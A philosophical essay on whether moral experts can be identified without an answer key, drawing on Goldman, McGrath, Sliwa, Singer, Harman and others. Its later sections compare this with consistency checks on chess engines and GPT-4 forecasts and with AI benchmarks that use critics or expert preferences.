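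The same goes for repairs and medical treatments, where people can watch the car start or the patient recover. Such problems often have thousands of possible answers, so luck is an unlikely explanation for success. A mechanic who picked blindly from 1,000 possible repairs would choose correctly twice in a row about once in a million tries.

Goldman adds that experts with good records can train other people or vouch for them, so a patient can reasonably trust a new doctor who has no record yet. But this chain of training and vouching has to start with somebody whose answers people have checked. Moral philosophers also train students, but it is much less clear that anyone has checked the answers of the people at the start of their chain.

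Counting heads is less useful than it looks. Suppose an expert, X, would accept a claim *H* with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. Learning that X accepts *H* multiplies the odds in its favour by 4. If a second expert, Y, accepts it too, the odds change by a further factor of

P(Y accepts *H* | X accepts *H*, *H* true) / P(Y accepts *H* | X accepts *H*, *H* false).

If Y is as accurate as X and reached the conclusion independently, Y's agreement multiplies the odds of *H* by 0.8 / 0.2, or another factor of 4. If Y always follows X, the factor is 1 / 1, so Y's agreement adds nothing. Goldman points out that Y needn't be a blind follower for this to happen. If Y goes along with X 80% of the time, whether or not *H* is true, the factor is 0.8 / 0.8, which is still 1. A hundred ethicists who learned their views from the same teacher may therefore be little better evidence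 than the teacher alone.

A layperson can also look for bias. Goldman cites a study which found that 38% of published reports on new cancer drugs funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Sakura would have a similar reason to be wary of an adviser who works for the hospital. But an adviser with nothing to gain could still be wrong about *w*.

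### McGrath's objection

Sarah McGrath, a philosopher at Princeton, thinks that moral questions have correct answers but that it is hard to find out who is good at answering them. In *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of their bioethics podcast, Pierson and Gibert asked her how anyone could identify a moral expert. She contrasted this with choosing a weather app, where a user can check a prediction of rain within half an hour by stepping outside. Peter Singer, a utilitarian, and Christine Korsgaard, a follower of Kant, disagree on many moral questions, and there is no similar way to check which of them is right. People therefore have to rely on their own moral judgement, which is what they wanted help with.

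Pierson pointed out that, as a consequence, people with terrible moral judgement will tend to choose advisers who share it, whereas someone with a terrible sense of direction can still find out who navigates well.

In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), McGrath presents a related problem for moral realists, who hold that there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion. People readily defer to physicists about facts that are hard to discover. If there are moral facts that are hard to discover, people should be equally willing to defer to whoever knows them. But they find it odd when a man who sees nothing wrong with eating meat gives it up purely because his wife says it is immoral. They don't find it odd when he takes her word that they should turn left because she has a better sense of direction. One explanation is that there is no moral fact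 for her to know.

*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests another explanation, that the man seems to be deferring to an equal, which would be suspicious in any subject. It would be just as strange for one of two equally good mathematicians to adopt the other's answer without a reason. *Ethics How Hard Can It Be* (2025) considers a further explanation, that moral truths may be easier to see than other truths, in which case people would rarely need experts. This is plausible when the question is whether torturing animals is wrong, but hardly plausible when the question is what value *w* should have.

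*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) argues that McGrath asks for too much in suggesting that people identify experts by checking their answers to controversial questions. Patients don't choose a doctor by asking how to cure cancer, and couldn't judge the answer if they did. And if Sakura may not trust an adviser without an independent check, she may not trust herself either, because she has no independent check on her own moral judgement.

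Sliwa thinks Sakura needs only some reason to believe that the adviser is more reliable than she is on this question. The adviser may be less biased, because the patient is Sakura's sister, or may have had more practice. Sliwa compares learning to recognise unfairness with learning to read X-rays, where people improve by seeing many examples.

This is a good defence of asking a friend for advice. But Sliwa also holds that nobody should settle a controversial question on one person's word. Her example is a painting that some experts attribute to Monet and others call a fake. The owner can't simply pick an expert, and neither can Sakura when her advisers say 3 and 8. The owner, though, can have the paint analysed. A pigment first made after Monet's death would be strong evidence that at least part of the painting was not his work.

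### Partial checks on moral judgement

McGrath says morality differs from other subjects only in degree, because she thinks people can get some evidence of who is reliable about moral questions. If Sakura and a friend have often disagreed about moral questions, and Sakura has usually come to agree with the friend after thinking it over, she has some reason to expect the friend to be right the next time they disagree. However, Sakura would also have often come to agree if the friend were merely persuasive.

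History might provide a longer record. Jeremy Bentham argued early on that animal suffering matters, and John Stuart Mill argued for the rights of women. Both were utilitarians, and Pierson asked whether their record makes today's utilitarians more likely to be right where others disagree with them. McGrath agreed that it counts in their favour, but said somebody would have to compare it with the records of Kantians and others. Even a fair comparison would judge past thinkers by present-day moral opinion. People who are confident that slavery was wrong can reasonably judge the thinkers of 1800 by their views on it, but they can't judge anyone this way on a question that is still open.

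The third possibility is to look at consequences. McGrath mentions the view that unrest in a society is evidence of injustice. On a smaller scale, people could check whether an adviser's clients lead better lives after taking the advice. This test might expose an adviser who keeps ruining friendships, but it won't work for Sakura's decision. If she keeps the machine, her own life may go better while the stranger dies. Judging whether that outcome was good overall would require weighing her benefit against the stranger's death, and the advisers disagree about how to do that.

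### Singer's case for moral expertise

Singer defended moral expertise in a short 1972 article, "Moral Experts". He argued that a person who understands moral concepts and arguments, and has plenty of time to collect information and think, should reach a sound conclusion more often than someone who lacks these advantages. Moral philosophers have the training and the time, so Singer thought they could be experts if they also learned the relevant facts. He expected such people to be more reliable because they avoid known causes of error, so his argument doesn't depend on a track record. Someone might trust a new thermometer in the same way, because of how the factory makes it.

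Pierson and Gibert asked McGrath about a later version of Singer's criteria, under which a moral expert can reason logically, has some understanding of ethics and its concepts, knows the main ethical theories, is well informed about the facts, and has time to reflect. McGrath replied that an undergraduate who paid attention in an introductory course would nearly qualify. Philosophy professors easily meet the criteria and still disagree with one another.

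Disagreement among experts limits how reliable they can all be. Suppose two professors answer the same yes/no questions and disagree on 30% of them. If every question has a right answer, one of the two is wrong each time they disagree, so their error rates add up to at least 30%. At least one of them is therefore wrong on 15% or more of the questions, though the calculation doesn't show which one.

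Both advisers might still be better than most people. Singer's criteria protect well against careless mistakes, and Sakura should prefer an adviser who has read the medical records to one who hasn't. But both of her advisers know the facts and reason well, so the criteria can't help her choose between them.

Rini's *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence* describes a related argument that training makes philosophers' moral intuitions more reliable. Its supporters compare philosophers to mathematicians and physicists, whose judgement people trust even when untrained people get the same questions wrong. The comparison is weaker than it looks because physics students can check their predictions against experiments, while philosophy students rely on philosophers to judge their essays.

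### Calibrating intuitions

Robert Cummins raised the same difficulty about intuitions themselves. In this debate, an intuition is an immediate judgement about a case, for example that it would be wrong to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people.

Philosophers often use these judgements in a method called reflective equilibrium, in which they test their principles and their judgements about cases against one another and revise either when they conflict (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Reflective Equilibrium*). Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, describes this as a standard scientific method with a new name, since scientists also fit theories to observations and sometimes reject an observation. But he argues that scientists, unlike philosophers, can calibrate the instruments they observe with. When Galileo's critics suspected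 that the mountains he saw on the moon came from his telescope, the right response was to point it at objects of known size and shape.

Irikefe's *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions* describes Cummins's requirements for a similar check on intuitions. The correct answers can't come from intuition or any other source that needs calibrating, and they can't be limited to cases on which everyone already agrees. That leaves only a fully worked-out theory of the subject. Cummins concludes that philosophers can calibrate intuition only once they have such a theory and no longer need intuition.

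Irikefe replies that eyesight would fail this test as well. An ophthalmologist who checks a patient's vision with a chart relies on her own. Galileo's check had the same weakness, because people had learned the sizes of earthly objects by looking at them. It also didn't prove that the telescope was accurate for the moon, and his opponent Martin Horky used this against him.

Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues propose a less demanding standard. They would accept checking an instrument on some cases if a theory of how it works gives a reason to trust it on the rest. They doubt that philosophers can currently meet even this standard, but Irikefe thinks philosophers can. Everyday judgements, such as that an act is cruel, would serve as the checked cases. The theory is that people use the same ability to judge a philosopher's hypothetical case, provided the case could easily happen in the actual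 world.

This gives people a reason to trust their reactions to a hospital dilemma more than their reactions to one about teleportation. But Sakura's advisers agree about the clear cases, much as two thermometers can agree in melting ice and in boiling water and still differ in a warm bath. Someone could find out which thermometer is wrong by testing both in a mixture of equal weights of ice-cold and boiling water, which should be close to 50 °C, but nobody has an equivalent test for *w*.

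Irikefe also cites a study by Kahane and colleagues, which found that people who thought it less wrong to sacrifice one person to save several were more lenient about misconduct in business (*r* = 0.31). He uses it to show that answers to philosophers' cases are connected to everyday moral attitudes. But the study compares one set of opinions with another, so it can't show that either set is accurate.

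### Whether moral facts explain anything

Gilbert Harman argued in 1977 that moral claims are cut off from observation in a way that scientific claims are not. A handout from Harvard (2022) presents his two main examples together. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the tracks of particles visible, and thinks, "That's a proton." Someone else turns a corner, sees young hoodlums setting fire to a cat, and thinks, "That's wrong."

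Both people react immediately to what they see, but Harman explains the two reactions differently. According to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022), he thinks the best explanation of the physicist's observation is that a proton went through the chamber. The best explanation of the other person's thought is that this person believes cruelty to animals is wrong. That explanation works whether or not cruelty really is wrong. If an observation supports only the claims that help explain it, the vapour trail supports a theory about protons, but the reaction to the burning cat doesn't support a theory about right and wrong.

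Nicholas Sturgeon replied that moral facts do explain things. According to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), he thinks they help to explain why people act as they do. A historian might say, for example, that Hitler gave certain orders because he was depraved. Sturgeon tests whether a moral fact explains something by asking what would have happened if the fact had been different. If the hoodlums had not been doing anything wrong, they would have been doing something else, such as feeding the cat, and the passer-by would not have thought it was wrong. On this reading, the wrongness makes a difference to the observation.

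A defender of Harman can instead suppose that the hoodlums burned the cat exactly as before, but that cruelty was not wrong. The passer-by would still have thought it was. Peped's *Summary* reports that Sturgeon accepts this and says the same of the physicist. If current physics were wildly mistaken and such trails had nothing to do with protons, a physicist trained in it would still have looked at the trail and thought of a proton.

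Sturgeon seems right that both observers depend on background beliefs, but physicists who disagree about a trail can usually find something else to look at. In a magnetic field, the paths of protons and electrons bend in opposite directions, and at the same speed the electron's path curves about 1,800 times more sharply. Physicists who disagree about which particle made the trail must therefore expect different pictures. Sakura's advisers expect the same medical outcomes, so nothing they observe could favour 3 over 8, even if Sturgeon is right that moral facts explain some of what people observe.

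### Whether perception and mathematics do any better

The philosopher William Alston argued that nobody can show that sense perception is reliable without relying on it. People who doubt their eyes can touch the object or photograph it, but then they have to trust their sense of touch or use their eyes to look at the photograph. Sliwa uses a similar argument against McGrath. If a source of belief needed a completely independent check before anyone could trust it, nobody could trust a thermometer or a telescope either.

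Perception still has an advantage, because people have several senses that can disagree. Irikefe quotes the philosopher Brian Weatherson, who says that sight and touch can check each other but that it is hard to see how to divide intuitions the same way. Irikefe objects that such a check would be like calibrating a platinum thermometer against a mercury thermometer that nobody has calibrated.

But two uncalibrated instruments can be evidence for each other's reliability. Suppose each thermometer shows a whole number from 1 to 100. If both readings were random, they would match about once in 100 tries, and the chance of ten matches in a row would be 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>. If they match ten times while the readings vary, something is making them agree. One measures electrical resistance and the other the expansion of a liquid, so they are unlikely to share a fault. The simplest explanation is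 that both respond to temperature. This doesn't answer Alston completely, since someone has to read the numbers, but agreement can turn weak trust in the instruments into strong trust.

People agree about many moral questions too, including the burning cat, though not about the value of *w*. Their agreement is weaker evidence because they often learned their answers from the same parents, teachers and religions, like Goldman's experts who follow a common leader. Agreement between societies with little contact would be better evidence, although feelings humans share by nature could also explain it.

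Mathematics has a different problem, because a proof checker can't confirm the axioms it starts from. Harman thought observation supports mathematics indirectly, because physicists need mathematics to explain what they see. His argument applies to the mathematics physicists use, but no experiment depends on the largest infinite sets that set theorists study. In *Morality and Mathematics* (2020), Justin Clarke-Doane argues that belief in mathematical facts is in many ways no easier to justify than belief in moral ones.

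Mathematicians can often manage without knowing which axioms are true. The continuum hypothesis, for example, is the claim that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, can neither refute nor prove it. One mathematician may add the hypothesis as an axiom and another may add its negation. They can still agree on what follows from each choice, and a computer can check their proofs.

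They can even say that both are right, and that each system of axioms describes its own kind of set. Mathematicians came to treat geometry this way in the nineteenth century. The angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees in Euclid's geometry and to less in hyperbolic geometry, and nobody has to choose between the two as pure mathematics. Which geometry fits physical space is a separate question, which physicists can investigate by measurement.

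Clarke-Doane thinks this solution fails for ethics. Suppose there are two kinds of obligation, one on which Sakura should count her sister 3 times as much as the stranger and another on which she should count her 8 times as much. Both advisers have then described something real, but there is still only one machine. Sakura has to decide which kind of obligation to act on, so her original problem remains. In *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), he makes the same argument against an easy route to moral realism. He grants that realism is easy to establish, but says the underlying problem is about action rather than truth or what moral words refer to.

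So ethics is not the only field that lacks a test for its basic principles. But a mathematician can usually be satisfied with an answer of the form "if these axioms, then this theorem", while Sakura can't act on "if *w* is 8, keep the machine" until she knows whether *w* is 8.

### Finding errors without an answer key

Some errors can be detected even when nobody knows the right answer. Leela Chess Zero plays chess far better than any person, so no grandmaster can check its evaluations. But a chess position and its mirror image should have the same winning chances if neither side can castle. Researchers found positions from real games for which Leela gave different chances to the two. At least one estimate in each pair must have been wrong, though the comparison doesn't show which.

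The same researchers asked GPT-4 about future events and compared its probabilities with one another. For any events A and B,

P(A) × P(B | A) = P(B) × P(A | B),

because both sides equal the probability that A and B both happen. Let A be a party winning the US presidency and B the same party winning the popular vote. If a forecaster says 50% for A and 90% for B given A, the left side is 45%. If the forecaster also says 60% for B and 60% for A given B, the right side is 36%. At least one of the four numbers has to change. GPT-4 strongly violated this rule more than half of the time.

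A consistency check can sometimes improve a forecast as well as find fault with it. Suppose a forecaster gives a treaty a 70% chance of passing and a 50% chance of failing. Subtracting 10 percentage points from each gives 60% and 40%, which add up to 100%. The table shows the sum of the squared errors on the two forecasts (lower is better).

| | 70% and 50% | 60% and 40% |
|---|---|---|
| The treaty passes | 0.34 | 0.32 |
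| The treaty fails | 0.74 | 0.72 |

The corrected forecasts score better whatever happens, so the forecaster should make the change without waiting for the result. But the corrected forecasts may still be terrible. If the treaty's real chance of passing was 5%, for example, the correction hardly helped.

Researchers have run similar checks on decisions about bail. A system that would release a defendant with five previous convictions, but detain an otherwise identical one with two, has almost certainly made a mistake, and people with very different views about bail could agree on that. An adviser who told Sakura to give up the machine if the stranger would gain 25 points, but to keep it if the stranger would gain 30, would be making the same kind of mistake. Pointing it out would force the adviser to change one verdict, but wouldn't settle which. Sakura's actual advisers are both consistent,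 so this kind of check wouldn't reveal a mistake by either of them.

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and replaces the answer key with a search for errors. AI models write mathematical questions and try to find mistakes in one another's answers. An answer counts as correct if no critic can point to a specific error that survives checking. A panel of AI judges rules on each alleged error, and people decide when the judges disagree. Checking one alleged error is much easier than marking a whole solution, since a person can often confirm a wrong step in a 50-page proof without following the rest. In a trial with eight models, the scores were stable and correlated with those from conventional tests.

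Marro and colleagues acknowledge that surviving criticism doesn't prove an answer correct. It is stronger evidence when the critics are better. Suppose half of all answers are right, and critics catch 80% of the wrong ones without ever condemning a right one. Of 100 answers, 50 right and 10 wrong ones survive, so a surviving answer has an 83% chance of being right. If the critics catch none of the wrong answers, everything survives and the chance stays at 50%.

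Researchers could plant factual and logical mistakes in moral advice and count how many the critics catch. But to plant a wrong value of *w*, they would first need to know a right one, so they couldn't tell whether critics of *w* catch 80% of the errors or none. Marro and colleagues say their method suits subjects in which wrong answers usually contain an error that someone can point to, and they give subjective evaluation as an example of a subject where this isn't the case.

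### A non-moral field with the same problem

Experts also supply the answer key in fields that have little to do with ethics. For example, the key for TASTE, a benchmark built by Baig, Joren and Benton, consists of experienced researchers' preferences between AI safety proposals.

These labels are probably better founded than a vote about *w*, because experienced researchers have watched many projects succeed or fail and so have had some feedback on their judgement. Luck affects any single project, but funding both proposals in all 92 pairs would provide some evidence about whether the researchers' preferences were good predictions.

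But money wouldn't settle every disagreement about the proposals. Two researchers might agree that one project has a 90% chance of a minor result and the other a 10% chance of a major one, and still disagree about which is better. They can calculate the answer if they agree on how much each result would be worth. Otherwise they are in much the same position as Sakura's advisers, even though their subject is machine learning.

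### Three conclusions someone might draw

The lack of a test for *w* is compatible with three views: that there is no moral truth, that there is a moral truth but no test for it, and that there is a good test that some people don't accept.

*Moral Skepticism* (2014) describes some reasons for doubting that there are moral truths. People often have nothing to offer in a moral argument except gut feelings that others don't share, and their moral views often seem to reflect their own interests or the customs they grew up with. These are reasonable grounds for doubt. The lack of a test for moral claims adds to them only if that lack would be surprising if there were moral truths.

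Suppose someone is 50% confident that there are no moral truths. They think there is a 95% chance that *w* would have no test if there were no moral truths, and an 80% chance if there were. Learning that *w* has no test should raise their confidence that there are no moral truths to only about 54%. Someone who found McGrath's puzzle convincing would expect moral truths to come with recognisable experts, so they might think there is only a 40% chance that *w* would have no test if there were moral truths. If they also started at 50%, their confidence should rise to about 70%. So the disagreement is mostly about how easy moral truths would be to detect if there were any.

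Concluding from the lack of a test alone that there is no truth requires believing that every truth has a test. That is very hard to believe, because the number of birds in Seoul at noon on the first day of 1600 was either odd or even, and nobody will ever find out which.

Even if there is no test for moral truths, people may still know some of them. Williamson (2022), in *Unexceptional Moral Knowledge*, argues that if there are moral truths, people know some of them. One objection is that moral properties don't cause anything, so nobody could detect them. Williamson answers that none of the main current theories of knowledge requires a causal connection. On this view, the passer-by can know that burning the cat is wrong without any instrument. Knowledge of *w* is harder to claim, because the advisers are equally well informed and disagree.

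There might also be a range of true values for *w*, as some metrologists allow for a length. If Sakura may reasonably use any *w* from 2 to 10, neither adviser's number is a mistake, and each adviser is wrong only to tell her that the other's number is one.

Finally, one side may have a good test that the other rejects. A utilitarian who thinks every survivor counts equally, so that *w* is 1, can test a hospital's policy by counting survivors. Sakura's advisers would both object that this leaves out what she owes her sister. Their objection doesn't prove the test wrong, because people sometimes reject good tests. Goldman says laypeople shouldn't favour creationists over evolutionary scientists even if the creationists outnumber them.

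If astronomers correctly predict an eclipse over Santa Fe, even someone who distrusts them will see the sky go dark. The utilitarian, however, can show Sakura's advisers only how many patients survived, which they already accept. The utilitarian may be right that *w* should be 1, but would need an argument to convince them that only the number of survivors matters.
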